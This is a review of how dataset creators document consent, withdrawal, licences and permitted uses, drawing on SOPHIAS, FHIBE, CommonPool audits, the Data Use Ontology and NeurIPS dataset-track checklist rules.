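*A Multimodal Dataset of Student Oral Presentations with Sensors and Evaluation Data* (Becerra, Cobos and Daza, 2026) describes SOPHIAS, a dataset from the Universidad Autónoma de Madrid. The researchers recorded 65 students giving 50 presentations in ordinary classes between March and May 2025, using webcams, microphones, eye-tracking glasses and smartwatches that measured heart rate. The paper answers most of the datasheet questions about collection, although it isn't laid out as a datasheet.

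The university's ethics committee approved the study, and Becerra and colleagues give the approval number. Students attended two preparatory sessions. The second introduced the sensors and ended with the consent form. Before recording, the researchers explained the study's purpose, the devices, the types of data and the intended research use.

Every participant signed a consent form and could choose which sensors to wear and whether to accept audio and video recording. Students were promised that refusing would not affect their grades. The promise matters because the presentations were coursework, and a teacher assessed them in the same room. But such a promise is easy to make, so readers should look for evidence that students felt free to refuse.

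The gaps in SOPHIAS's smartwatch data show that students had a real choice about consent. Of the 46 undergraduates who presented alone, 25 have smartwatch data as presenters. Becerra and colleagues explain that a student whose watch record is entirely missing did not consent, which means that 21 of the 46 refused. The missing data make research harder and may bias the results. If nervous speakers were more likely to refuse the watch, the remaining heart rates would understate how stressful presenting is.

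The researchers replaced names with random identifiers and silenced any names they detected in the audio. They did not blur faces, because expressions and gaze are part of the dataset's purpose, and they state that they don't treat the data as fully anonymised. Participants explicitly agreed to let their recordings be used in academic publications and reused for research under controlled conditions.

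"Controlled" means that users must sign an agreement not to identify anyone or pass on the recordings, even in encrypted form or as extracted features. The researchers give access to anyone who accepts these terms. "Research" includes work by companies, such as developing and comparing algorithms. Becerra and colleagues describe the consent form but don't reproduce it. Quoting one sentence of it would have shown readers whether the students realised that companies could use their recordings.

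The answer on withdrawal is the weakest, because a student who reads it can't predict what would happen to their video. The researchers will review any request and decide what to remove while keeping the dataset coherent. They set no deadline and don't say whether they would ask existing users to delete their copies. They do need some discretion, since a recording of a group presentation includes the voices of four or five people.

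### FHIBE and the price of consent

FHIBE contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Its creators followed many of the recommendations in *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation* (2023), including explicit consent from everyone identifiable in an image, plain-language forms and a way to revoke consent.

Sony AI required the vendors' messages to participants to cover eleven points, including the pay range, the public release of the images, and risks such as deepfakes and catfishing (using another person's pictures to create a false identity). Everyone in a photograph had to sign a consent form. The company told vendors not to offer rewards for recruiting friends and to limit sign-up help to technical support, because participants might otherwise feel rushed or pressured.

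All of this took place in English, although 71.5% of the images come from lower-middle-income economies. Participants had to answer two of three language questions correctly. In the published example, they had to identify a word similar in meaning to "significant", which is a weak test of whether someone understands a form about biometric data.

Hutiri and Hoag summarise the notice and the consent form instead of quoting them. The messages had to state that the images would be shared publicly to "develop and evaluate" AI. The terms of use are much narrower, allowing users to evaluate models with FHIBE but not to train them on it, except to detect or reduce bias. If Sony later relaxed the terms, a reader would need the exact wording of the form to know whether participants had already agreed to the wider use.

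A signed form also doesn't prove that the person in the picture signed it. Xiang and colleagues suspected that some participants had submitted other people's photographs for the money, and that higher pay for hard-to-recruit groups had encouraged this. They removed 3,848 suspect images, then searched online for a random 400 of the remaining 2,017 people and found 14, or 3.5%. This is a rare attempt to measure how far consent forms can be trusted, though a picture found online may still be the participant's own.

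The consent process was expensive. Sony AI paid about $308,500 for 28,703 photographs, or $10.75 each, and excluded 5,855 of them, about a fifth, because of problems with consent or copyright forms. Quality checks, legal services and a data platform cost about $450,000 more. The total comes to about $74 for each photograph in the released dataset, not counting the time of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project.

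| What a user needs to know | SOPHIAS | FHIBE |
|---|---|---|
| Who can obtain the data | Anyone who signs the usage agreement | Anyone who registers and accepts the terms of use |
| Commercial use | Yes, for research and development | Yes, within the permitted purposes |
| Training models | Yes, if released models don't compromise confidentiality | Only to detect or reduce bias |
| Passing on the recordings or images | Prohibited | Prohibited |
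| How long the creators may keep a person's data | No limit in the published description | At most 20 years |
| Withdrawal | Researchers review each request | Sony AI acts within 30 days |

### Why withdrawal fails after release

FHIBE has an unusually thorough withdrawal procedure. Participants can ask Sony AI by email or through its website to delete all or some of their data, and they keep their payment. The company checks the person's identity and uploads a new version of the dataset without the images. It then emails every user telling them to delete the old version, as the terms of use require. Where possible, it replaces each removed image with one of a person of similar age, ancestry and pronouns, so the dataset remains useful for measuring bias.

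The procedure only works because Sony AI keeps a list of everyone who has downloaded FHIBE and stores participants' contact details separately from the images. Datasets that anyone can download anonymously have no such list. *HABIT* (2026) presents a dataset of people's movements for training robots. Before release, the researchers would delete a participant's videos everywhere, including backups. After release, they promise to remove the videos within fourteen business days from the copies they control, but the consent form warns that they can't recall copies others have already downloaded.

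Even a user who deletes the files may have already trained a model on them. Training adjusts the model's parameters a little for each batch of examples, and each adjustment builds on the earlier ones, so there is no separate entry for each person that an engineer could erase. The sure way to remove someone's influence is to retrain the model from scratch without their data, which is expensive for a large model. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) concludes that withdrawal after training is pointless for preventing, for example, a model from reproducing someone's personal data.

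Pistilli and Trevelin describe a partial remedy called SISA. Engineers split the training data into shards, train a separate model on each, and combine the models' answers. When someone withdraws consent, they retrain only the model whose shard contained that person's data. With 20 equal shards, one withdrawal means retraining on at most 5% of the data. But if 50 people at random withdrew together, engineers would have to retrain about 18 of the 20 models. Retraining also doesn't remove text or images that the old model has already produced.

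FHIBE participants agreed that withdrawing would not affect software or publications others had already derived from their data. They are still better protected than most, because a model tested on a photograph normally retains nothing from it. The ban on training does more to make their consent revocable than the 30-day deadline does, so the answer on withdrawal needs to be read with the answer on permitted uses.

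### Answers on impact assessment

Finally, creators must report whether anyone has analysed how the dataset and its use could affect the people in it, and what the analysis found. Lawyers and Sony's AI ethics office carried out such an assessment for FHIBE. Hutiri and Hoag list the dangers it identified, including deepfakes, the sale of images for advertising or politics, and discrimination in places where someone's pronouns are sensitive information. They also list countermeasures, such as letting participants decline to give their pronouns and releasing figures on disability and pregnancy only in aggregate.

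They consider harm about as likely as it is from posting pictures on social media. This seems to understate the risk slightly, since few people post their photograph with a structured record of their age, ancestry and skin tone. But because they write out the risks, a reader can disagree with the estimate.

Other creators give a prediction or a plan instead of saying clearly that they did no analysis. *Long Code Arena* (2024) presents tests for AI programming tools, built from public software projects. Its creators expect "at most limited impact" because the dataset isn't about individuals, though they mention that users might trace code to its author and contact that person. *Holistic Evaluation of Text-To-Image Models* refers to its discussion of limitations, and the researchers plan to study the impact later.

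### Scraped data and other people's permission

Creators of scraped datasets usually have not obtained consent. Some say so but also cite a different kind of permission, which can make their answer about consent look better than it is.

| Dataset | Did people know? | What the creators offer on consent |
|---|---|---|
| *DataComp-LM* | No | They respect websites' robots.txt files |
| *Long Code Arena* | No | They used only code with permissive licences |
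| *LAION-5B* | Not necessarily | People in a photograph might not have agreed to its upload; anyone can ask the website to delete it |

*LAION-5B* (2022), the paper on the image collection of that name, discusses the people in the pictures more candidly than most such papers. However, it describes the removal procedure as a way for people to "revoke their consent", although nobody had asked for their consent. The collection is distributed only as links, so deleting an image from the website that hosts it makes it unavailable to future users, but copies remain on the computers of everyone who has already downloaded it.

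In all three cases, the permission would come from whoever runs a website or owns a copyright, who may not be the person in the data. A wedding photographer can publish a picture under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, even if the guests have not agreed to this. *Excavating "Excavating AI"* points out that Creative Commons licences, a standard set of permissions for sharing works, and fair use both concern copyright, and that neither amounts to informed consent. It adds that consent has to come beforehand, so an offer to remove people later is no substitute. FHIBE's creators required both a consent form from each person in a photograph and a copyright agreement from whoever held the rights.

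Fabris and colleagues give MS-Celeb-1M as an example of the confusion. It was supposed to contain only pictures of celebrities, which its creators thought would let them distribute it under certain licences. It turned out to include people who merely had an online presence, and its creators withdrew it. Fabris and colleagues also doubt that setting a profile to "public" amounts to agreeing to be in a published dataset for years to come.

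### How website owners refuse

The statement "we respect robots.txt" is incomplete even as evidence of what owners want, because owners can refuse in several other ways. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, looked for four kinds of signal in CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion web images. They used its two smallest official versions and kept only the English-captioned images they could still download, leaving 4.8 million in one and 47.7 million in the other.

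The researchers looked for copyright notices in the captions, the text visible in the images and the copyright field that cameras and editing programs can write into a file. They checked for watermarks by labelling a random sample of images by hand. They also identified the 50 web domains that supplied the most images, about 45% of the total. Two people read and classified those domains' terms of service, and a program collected their robots.txt files.

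| Signal | Images examined | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright notice or copyright field | 47.7 million | 1.22 million (2.55%), which suggests about 122 million in all of CommonPool |
| Watermark | 955 | 106 (11%, with a 95% confidence interval of 9–13%) |
| Terms of service | 2.1 million from the top 50 domains | 60% came from domains that prohibit scraping; 33% from domains that allow only personal, research or non-commercial use |
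| robots.txt | 1.13 million from the top 50 domains | 48% came from sites that completely shut out GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler |

The signals hardly overlapped. Most of the copyright claims were in the file metadata, which a person looking at the picture would not see. Software was also poor at finding watermarks in the CommonPool sample. No detector scored above 55 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines missed watermarks with false alarms, although the best detector scored 97 on a standard test set. A dataset creator who wanted to respect watermarks could not rely on these tools.

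A site owner's refusal in robots.txt may have no effect because owners address their instructions to particular programs by name. Many exclude GPTBot, but a person who downloads CommonPool uses a program that doesn't identify itself as GPTBot, so the exclusion doesn't apply. Among images from sites with a rule for all programs, only 3.9% came from sites that used it to exclude every program.

Sites that supplied 313,920 of the images now completely block Common Crawl's crawler, which built the web archive that CommonPool's links came from. Since that crawler obeys robots.txt, Lee and colleagues suspect that the sites' owners added the block after the archive had copied their pages. CommonPool's links still direct downloaders to those sites.

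The 60% figure may be too high or too low because CommonPool includes the address of each image but not of the page where it appeared. Many sites store their pictures with another company, such as Amazon, whose terms reveal little about what the page's owner wanted. A copyright notice is also weak evidence of refusal, since people who are happy to share their work often sign it too. Terms of service are stronger evidence, but Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) found in *Consent in Crisis*, a study of text datasets, that a site's terms can contradict its robots.txt.

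Lee and colleagues recommend that dataset creators publish page addresses along with image addresses. They also recommend that owners and developers adopt one common signal for AI training, preferably one in which silence means no. Creators could already report in a datasheet which existing signals they checked and when. Even a perfect system would record only the owners' wishes, so the guests in the wedding photograph would still have no say.

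### Can anyone consent to a web-scale dataset?

Some critics think the consent question makes little sense for datasets of this size. Pistilli and Trevelin, of the AI company Hugging Face, argue that consent fits AI training badly even when developers ask for it. People can agree to the first use of their data, but they can't foresee what a generative model will do with it. A voice actor who agrees to narrate audiobooks may later hear a generated copy of their voice endorsing a politician. Consent also weakens over time, because developers keep modifying a model and may train later ones on its output. Their third objection, which they call the "autonomy trap," is that people who consent help build systems that later restrict their own choices, as when lenders use a model trained on financial records to limit who can borrow.

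SOPHIAS shows that the first objection applies to careful projects too. The students agreed to research on presentations, and a company could use the recordings to develop an algorithm that detects nervousness. The students might not accept its use in job interviews, and no consent form could list every such case.

*How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* adds that consumers have no real bargaining power with online platforms, and that one participant in a conversation can't consent for the others, because the conversation belongs to all of them. The same is true of forum threads and group photographs.

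Scraped data also poses practical obstacles to consent. To ask the people in CommonPool's images for consent, its creators would first have to identify them, perhaps with face recognition, which would invade their privacy further. Replacing the images with 12.8 billion newly commissioned photographs would cost about $138 billion at FHIBE's price of $10.75 each.

These are good reasons to doubt that consent could ever justify a dataset like CommonPool, but weaker reasons to drop the question about consent, since a creator can answer "no". The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, advises creators to document either how they obtained consent or why they didn't need it. Its guidance borrows the term "consentability" from the legal scholar Nancy Kim, who uses it partly to ask whether valid consent to an act is possible at all. A creator who thinks valid consent was impossible can explain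 why and describe what protects people instead.

A plain "no" to the question about consent is useful to downstream users, who then know to look for another legal ground. Hong and colleagues note that Oregon's privacy law requires opt-in consent for sensitive data, including biometric data. A company subject to that law would break it as soon as it used images containing such data from CommonPool without asking. Its engineers would see the problem if the datasheet answered "no", but might feel reassured if it answered "we respect robots.txt".

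The answer is more helpful for choosing between a scraped dataset and a consented one than between two scraped datasets, since it would be "no" for both scraped ones. Consented datasets are now a realistic option for testing image software, though not for training large models.

Creators also have a motive to avoid answering "no" when a datasheet asks whether people consented. The Partnership on AI warns that opposing lawyers could obtain a dataset's documentation in a lawsuit, and a written "no" could then count against its creators. An answer that cites robots.txt or a licence is best read as meaning that nobody asked the people in the data.

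## How permitted and forbidden uses are stated

Downstream users can respect the limits people set on their data only if the dataset's creators pass those limits on. Creators do this by answering the datasheet's questions on uses, distribution and maintenance, which cover what others may do with the dataset, what they should avoid, and how long anyone may keep the data.

### The questions on uses

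Creators list the tasks people have already used the dataset for, link to any collection of papers or systems that use it, and suggest other suitable tasks. They describe anything about the data or its collection that could lead to unfair treatment, legal risk or financial harm, and what a user could do to reduce these risks. They also name any tasks nobody should use the dataset for.

The question about harm is the hardest to answer, because creators have to work out the consequences of facts they recorded elsewhere. Labeled Faces in the Wild, for example, contains very few young people. The trial datasheet lists this among the dataset's weaknesses but doesn't mention it in the answer about harm. A useful answer would add that age-checking software trained on these pictures may fail on teenagers, so its developers should test it on other pictures first.

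A datasheet's suggested tasks can also weaken its warnings. Gebru and colleagues suggest using these photographs for face identification, which means naming an unknown face. They cite a paper on "identifying a person of interest from a media collection", and "person of interest" is a police term. Two answers later, they advise against using the dataset for law enforcement.

### Licences, third parties and time limits

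Datasheets for Datasets asks creators to state, before they release a dataset, who will receive it, how and when, and under what licence or terms of use. A licence is a copyright owner's permission to copy or adapt a work, while terms of use are a contract between a provider and each user. Creators are also asked to link to the licence or terms, or reproduce them, and to mention any fees.

Dataset creators must also report restrictions that third parties place on the data. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an audit of text datasets, gives the example of SQuAD, a reading test for language models. Its creators paid crowd workers to write over 100,000 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. They can license the questions, but they don't own the paragraphs. Most developers nevertheless seem to assume that they alone own their datasets.

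The faces datasheet contains a similar mistake. It lists no third-party restrictions, but the newspapers' copyright in the pictures, noted in the previous answer, is such a restriction.

The question on export controls also covers "other regulatory restrictions". European limits on sending personal data to other countries belong in the answer, but a creator who associates export controls with weapons could easily write "none".

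If the dataset relates to people, creators must report any limit on how long they may keep the data and how they will enforce it. Like withdrawal, the limit is hard to enforce because other users have copies of the data.

### Advice, licence and consent

In a datasheet, "for research only" can refer to a creator's recommendation, a licence condition or a limit that data subjects agreed to, and these have very different effects.

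| | Creator's advice | Licence or terms of use | Limit set by consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it appears | Uses | Distribution | Collection; Maintenance for time limits |
| Who decides it | The creator | Whoever owns the copyright or controls access | The data subjects, by agreeing to a particular form |
| What a user risks by ignoring it | Criticism | A lawsuit for infringement or breach of contract | Breaking data protection law, where it applies |
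| How the creator can change it | By editing the datasheet | By issuing new terms, usually only for new copies | By asking the data subjects again |

Suppose a university photographs 2,000 volunteers. The consent form reads, "The university may share my pictures for academic research until 2030". The datasheet advises against using the pictures for surveillance. A staff member then uploads them under the Creative Commons Attribution licence, which lets anyone use a work for any purpose, including commercial ones, as long as they credit its source.

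| Proposed use | Advice | Licence | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A university compares face recognition methods | No objection | Allows it | Covers it |
| A university lab develops a way to track people through crowds | Against | Allows it | Covers it |
| A company builds a till that estimates customers' ages | No objection | Allows it | Does not cover it |
| A company's researchers publish a paper on face recognition | No objection | Allows it | Unclear |

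The company that builds the till has the university's permission, but that covers only the copyright, which is all the university owned. The volunteers never agreed to a commercial product. If the GDPR applies, the company needs its own legal ground for processing their faces, and this consent form doesn't provide one. The university also broke its promise by publishing the pictures on terms that let anyone use them for anything.

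The crowd-tracking project conflicts only with the advice. The lab can ignore that advice without breaching the licence or the consent form, although some volunteers might object if they knew about the project.

The last row of the table is unclear because "academic research" could describe either who does the work or why they do it. Committees that control access to medical data face the same problem with consent forms that prohibit "commercial use". *The Data Use Ontology to streamline responsible access to human biomedical datasets* (Lawson, Cabili and colleagues, 2021) reports that some committees read this as excluding companies, while others exclude only commercial purposes, regardless of who pursues them.

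In 2030, the university will have to stop sharing the pictures. But it cannot revoke the Creative Commons licence, so people who already have copies can still cite it as permission to use them. The university could have avoided most of these conflicts by basing its terms of use on the consent form and including a research-only condition and a deletion date. A user who finds such a conflict should follow the narrowest limit, but someone who reads only the licence won't know that a narrower limit exists.

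### The Data Provenance Initiative's audits

Even a dataset's licence may be hard to establish. In 2023, the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of machine learning researchers and lawyers, checked the licences of 1,858 text datasets. The datasets came from 44 popular collections for fine-tuning, when developers adapt a language model to follow instructions or converse.

For each dataset, the auditors gathered every licence mentioned on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, three sites where people find or download datasets. They then looked for a licence that the dataset's authors had given to the data rather than to the accompanying code. They classified this licence by whether it allowed commercial use, required users to credit the source, or required them to release adaptations under the same licence. Where a dataset had several licences, they applied the strictest.

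Mahari and colleagues report that the sites omitted licences for about 70% of the datasets, and give an error rate of over 50%. The sites' labels failed to match the auditors' findings for 57% of datasets on GitHub, 65% on Hugging Face and 46% on Papers with Code, but most of these mismatches were omissions, so the error rate needs careful interpretation. The published counts also allow a stricter calculation that includes only the licences a site stated.

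| Site | Datasets with no licence stated | Stated licences in the wrong category | Restricted datasets labelled as open to commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 170 of 519 (33%) | 58 of 432 (13%) |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 309 of 569 (54%) | 122 of 432 (28%) |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 81 of 559 (14%) | 7 of 432 (2%) |

"Wrong in over half of cases" is true only of the licences stated on Hugging Face, not those on the other two sites. For 175 of the 309 wrong labels on Hugging Face, the auditors found no licence from the authors. They think contributors often mistook the code's licence for the data's. The last column shows the most harmful error, because a company that trusts such a label will do what the authors prohibited.

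The auditors' search reduced the share of datasets without a licence to 31%, so most of the missing information existed somewhere. Their results describe popular fine-tuning datasets in 2023. Between 50% and 80% of datasets released before 2022 had no licence, compared with 12% of those released in 2023.

The initiative later extended its work to speech and video. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) examined 3,916 datasets and compared each one's licence with the terms of its sources. It measured text in tokens (pieces of words) and speech and video in hours.

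| | Text | Speech | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets examined | 3,717 | 95 | 104 |
| Datasets with a non-commercial licence | 25% | 33% | 32% |
| Content with a non-commercial restriction on at least one source | 99.8% | 78% | 99% |
| Content whose dataset licence is inconsistent with its sources' terms | 79% | 55% | 65% |
| Datasets with no licence or statement of intended use | 19% | 14% | 36% |

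YouTube supplied 69% of the speech and 71% of the video. Its terms prohibit outsiders from crawling the site, even for videos uploaded under a permissive licence. For text, the restrictions often come from companies such as OpenAI, whose terms prohibit customers from using a model's output to develop competing models.

These figures may overstate how much content is off limits, because one restricted source is enough for a whole dataset to count as restricted. Longpre and colleagues also leave open whether such terms are enforceable. OpenAI's terms, for example, may not bind someone who downloads a dataset that another person generated. Still, the gap between a quarter of text datasets and nearly all text content shows how little a dataset's own licence reveals about restrictions on its sources. A full answer to the datasheet question on third-party restrictions would supply much of that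 missing information.

### Conditions that disappear downstream

Restrictions also get lost when people build on a dataset. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced licences from datasets to the models trained on them, and then to applications. Only 20.7% of non-commercial licences on datasets reappeared as non-commercial licences on the models. For share-alike licences, which require adaptations to carry the same terms, the figure was 3.9%.

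Whether this breaks the law depends on whether a trained model counts as a "derivative" or "adapted" work, the terms used in licences written for software and creative works. Mahari and colleagues explain that this is unclear. If a model doesn't count, its developer may have no duty to copy the dataset's conditions. US law sometimes permits copying without a licence as fair use, but Mahari and colleagues expect this defence to be weaker for datasets made specifically for machine learning than for scraped text, because their makers sell or share them to train models.

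Even permissive licences usually require anyone who passes on the work to include the licence text and a copyright notice. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked 1,015 datasets labelled with one of three common permissive licences. They found that 96.5% lacked the full licence text and only 2.3% had both the text and a copyright notice. They argue that anyone using the other datasets may have no valid permission. This risk seems small in practice, since the label makes the creator's wishes fairly clear, but a missing copyright notice makes it harder for later users to find out whose data they have.

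### Codes for permitted use

Health researchers have tried to replace ambiguous phrases with standard codes. *Getting your DUCs in a row* describes a first set of 19 "Consent Codes" from 2016, whose meanings users could not vary or reverse. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, an international standards body, based the Data Use Ontology on these codes and approved it in 2019.

By June 2021, the ontology had 25 terms of two kinds. Permissions describe the research people agreed to, such as "general research use" or "disease specific research". Modifiers add conditions, such as a requirement to collaborate with the data's creators. The permissions form a hierarchy, so software can compare a request with a dataset. Suppose one dataset is open to general research, a second to health research, and a third only to research on melanoma. A melanoma researcher can use all three, an asthma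 researcher can use the first two, and a historian of migration can use only the first.

The Broad Institute, a genomics research centre in Massachusetts, built software that makes this comparison and recommends a decision. Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Algorithms to Improve Decision-Making Workflows for Genomic Data Access and Management*, report that its recommendations matched a human committee's decisions on all 51 test requests. This is encouraging, but with so few requests, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 6%.

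The codes are most useful when researchers write them into the consent form, because participants then agree to the same condition that later users see. For older datasets, someone has to translate the form into codes, and two people may translate it differently. The ontology omits rare or complicated conditions to stay simple.

Lawson and colleagues count over 200,000 coded datasets, but 203,900 of them belong to one Japanese biobank network that treats every sample as a dataset. The other organisations together had coded about 2,500. Only 2.6% of the people who applied for one group of cancer datasets in 2020 had used the search tool based on the codes.

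Machine learning datasets can now carry the same codes. In February 2026, the consortium MLCommons (2026) added them to version 1.1 of its machine-readable format, Croissant, along with a general language for writing permissions and prohibitions. Software can check automatically whether a dataset's conditions allow a proposed use, but it relies on the purpose the user declares, and a dishonest user can declare a permitted one. MLCommons therefore overstates what the codes can do when it presents the format as "an active enforcer of data governance".

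Codes can also contain errors that would be obvious in prose. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* describes one example as permitting general research for non-commercial purposes, but the example's code permits only health, medical or biomedical research. Software that read the code would reject a historian's non-commercial project, although the written description allows it.

### Licences that restrict behaviour

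The ontology defines permissions by kind of research, whereas a behavioural-use licence prohibits particular acts, such as harassment or spreading disinformation. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) proposed such licences so that developers and people who create data could legally enforce their views on responsible use. If a datasheet's advice against surveillance were a licence condition, the university in the example above could sue the lab that ignored it.

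Developers have mostly adopted these licences for models. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, found them on 12.1% of the nearly 650,000 licensed models on Hugging Face. Their licence generator has 10 compulsory and 15 optional clauses, and people used it to write 308 licences in 14 months. It covers models, source code and applications, but not datasets. Datasets can still carry similar conditions, such as FHIBE's restriction on training.

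Licences word the same prohibition differently. One prohibits defaming or harassing others, while another also covers "bullying". A developer who combines works under both licences must comply with both. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024), which examined over 170,000 model repositories, recommends standard wording to avoid confusion, while allowing special clauses in fields such as medicine.

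Supporters of open-source software object to any licence that restricts use, because they regard the freedom to run a program for any purpose as essential. Violations are also hard to find, and McDuff and colleagues, who favour such licences, acknowledge that tools for detecting them are "severely lacking". Existing software can detect a licensed component in a product, but not whether the product's owner uses it to harass people. Small organisations can rarely investigate this themselves.

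Behavioural clauses also reflect the licensor's values, which may differ from those of the data subjects. For example, if a patient agreed only to cancer research, a clause against disinformation does not limit the use of their data to that research.

### Why a warning is not enough

An answer to "Are there tasks for which the dataset should not be used?" doesn't bind users, because a datasheet only describes the dataset. A user who reads "not for law enforcement" and sells software built with the dataset to the police hasn't broken any agreement. The warning works only on people who want to behave well, though an engineer can show it to a manager, and a company that ignored it can't easily plead ignorance later.

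A statement of permitted and forbidden uses also covers only what its writers thought of, and Gebru and colleagues concede that creators cannot anticipate every use or misuse. The makers of a 2007 test for matching pairs of photographs could hardly have listed everything that someone might later do with named faces.

Listing forbidden uses causes part of the difficulty, because anything missing from the list appears to be allowed. A creator who lists permitted uses instead doesn't have to predict misuse, because any other use needs a new decision. Consent for a stated purpose works this way, as do the permissions in the Data Use Ontology. However, a short list of permitted uses also blocks harmless uses that nobody foresaw, so someone has to be available to consider them.

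Under gated access, someone reviews each user's application before releasing the data, and users usually sign a data use agreement. For health data, a data access committee decides whether to grant access. Rahimzadeh and colleagues describe three checks: whether the proposed use fits the participants' consent, whether the applicant is qualified and entitled to have the data, and whether the project has the necessary ethical and regulatory approvals.

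The agreement then makes the advice binding. *The Data Tags Suite (DATS) model* gives typical examples. Users commonly promise not to re-identify anyone. Some agreements forbid publishing a statistic that describes only one person, and others require users to submit papers for review before publication. As with FHIBE, the creator also knows whom to contact when a participant withdraws or a retention limit expires.

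Committees are slow and follow no common procedure, so two may decide the same request differently. They rarely publish their decisions. Refusing too many requests wastes data that participants wanted researchers to use, and applicants without institutional backing may struggle to qualify. Software could help with routine requests, but only 43% of the committee members surveyed in *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data* expected standard codes to make reviews more consistent.

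Creators who gate access also can't see what approved users do with the files after downloading them. Some creators instead keep the data on their own computers and let users analyse it there, which gives the creators more control but works poorly for large-scale training. A gate has to be in place from the first release because it has no effect on copies already in circulation, including copies of datasets their creators have withdrawn.

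Committee review would be unrealistic for the most popular datasets. At ten minutes each, reviewing the two million downloads of CommonPool and related datasets would have taken about 190 years of full-time work. Many were probably repeat downloads, but reviewing even a tenth of them would overwhelm a research team. FHIBE and the student recordings in SOPHIAS instead require registration and a signed agreement, without individual review. This takes much less work, but the creator has to trust what each user says they will do with the data.

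## How peer reviewers use the answers

Peer review is a useful time to read a dataset's documentation because the dataset's creators still need the reviewers' approval. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has the most developed rules for reviewing this documentation. It opened a track for dataset papers in 2021, and by 2025 the track had grown to 1,995 submissions and 2,680 reviewers, according to NeurIPS. NeurIPS renamed the track from "Datasets and Benchmarks" to "Evaluations and Datasets" in its 2026 call for papers (NeurIPS, 2026).

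Suppose a team has copied 50,000 public posts from a forum for people with diabetes. It wants to publish them at NeurIPS as a test of whether chatbots give sound medical advice. The people who wrote the posts know nothing about the project.

### What the authors submit

Along with the paper, authors submit a link to the dataset and a Croissant file, which describes the dataset in fields that software can read. NeurIPS (2026) requires two kinds of field. The core fields include the dataset's name, licence, files and columns, and sites such as Hugging Face and Kaggle fill in most of them automatically. The "Responsible AI" (RAI) fields cover matters such as bias and personal data. Authors have to write these themselves, and NeurIPS may reject a paper that lacks them.

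The rules apply only to new datasets. The NeurIPS (2026) FAQ exempts authors who only lightly process existing data to build a new test. A paper that reuses an old collection of face images may therefore contain no new answers about the people pictured.

Reviewers must be able to open the dataset without asking its creators personally, and the data for an accepted paper must be public by the deadline for the final version. NeurIPS allows gated access only where the public good requires it, as with sensitive medical data. The access procedure must also be established, quick, open to a large section of the public and able to last for years. NeurIPS gives the example of PhysioNet, a repository of medical data whose users learn how to handle data about people before they get access.

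Open access helps reviewers and later researchers, but it makes withdrawal harder because the creators have no list of users like the one Sony AI keeps for FHIBE. A team that wanted such a list might first have to convince NeurIPS that its data was sensitive enough to need restricted access.

### Consent in the paper checklist

Authors also answer a checklist of 16 questions at the end of the paper, giving yes, no or "N/A" and a short justification for each. NeurIPS rejects papers without the checklist before review. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026), an unrelated paper about language models, includes the questions with their instructions. Five of the questions directly concern data about people.

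| Item | What authors must show | Guidance on people and their data |
|---|---|---|
| 11. Safeguards | Precautions for releases with a high risk of misuse, such as scraped datasets | Describe how they avoided releasing unsafe images |
| 12. Existing assets | Credit, licences and terms of use for other people's data, code and models | For scraped data, give the source's copyright and terms of service |
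| 13. New assets | Documentation supplied with the dataset | Discuss whether and how they obtained consent |
| 14. Crowdsourcing and human subjects | Full instructions to participants, with screenshots and pay | Pay at least the minimum wage in the data collector's country |
| 15. Ethical review | Risks to participants, whether participants knew of them, and approval by a review board | Follow local rules, which vary between countries |

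Consent appears only in the guidance to item 13, which concerns consent "from people whose asset is used". An older version of the NeurIPS checklist had a separate question about consent from the people whose data the authors used. The new wording is worse because an asset in this checklist is code, data or a model, so the phrase seems to mean the asset's owners. For the forum posts, the owner could be the company that runs the site rather than the patients. NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) have the same problem, as their passage on consent is about "the data owner's permission".

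The team can probably answer "N/A" to items 14 and 15, since US review boards often decide that copying public pages isn't research on human subjects. It can answer "yes" to item 13 because it has written a Croissant file. So the team could complete all five items without clearly stating that no patient consented.

In item 9 of the NeurIPS checklist, authors confirm that their research conforms to the conference's Code of Ethics. In that code, NeurIPS tells anyone who creates a dataset with real people's data to ask for explicit consent or explain why they couldn't. This improves on the datasheet, where a bare "no" is enough. But a single "yes" to item 9 covers both this rule and everything else in the code.

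NeurIPS (2026) reminds reviewers that a "no" answer is typically not a reason for rejection, and that they should reward authors who are open about limitations.

### From datasheets to required files

Aroyo, Locatello and colleagues (2025) recall in *NeurIPS Datasets & Benchmarks* that, in 2024, NeurIPS still encouraged but did not require dataset creators to use datasheets or similar documents. Reviewers had no reliable, standard way to compare a dataset with good practice, so their judgements were inconsistent. The organisers also encouraged Croissant files that year, but the tools were immature and many authors found the files burdensome to produce. Once the main hosting sites could generate the files, NeurIPS made them compulsory for 2025.

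The RAI fields were optional in 2025, and very few authors filled them in. The track's chairs made them compulsory the next year. In *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) explain that they agreed on a minimal set of fields with the team that develops them. They hope that standard information will reduce misuse and misleading conclusions.

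In *Croissant Baker*, Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues (2026) measured how widely authors met the 2025 requirement. They tried to fetch a Croissant file from the web address that each of the 497 accepted papers gave for its dataset, and succeeded for 426 papers, or 85.7%.

| Where the paper's dataset was | Accepted papers | With a retrievable Croissant file |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 321 | 319 |
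| Kaggle | 36 | 36 |
| GitHub | 19 | 19 |
| Dataverse | 11 | 11 |
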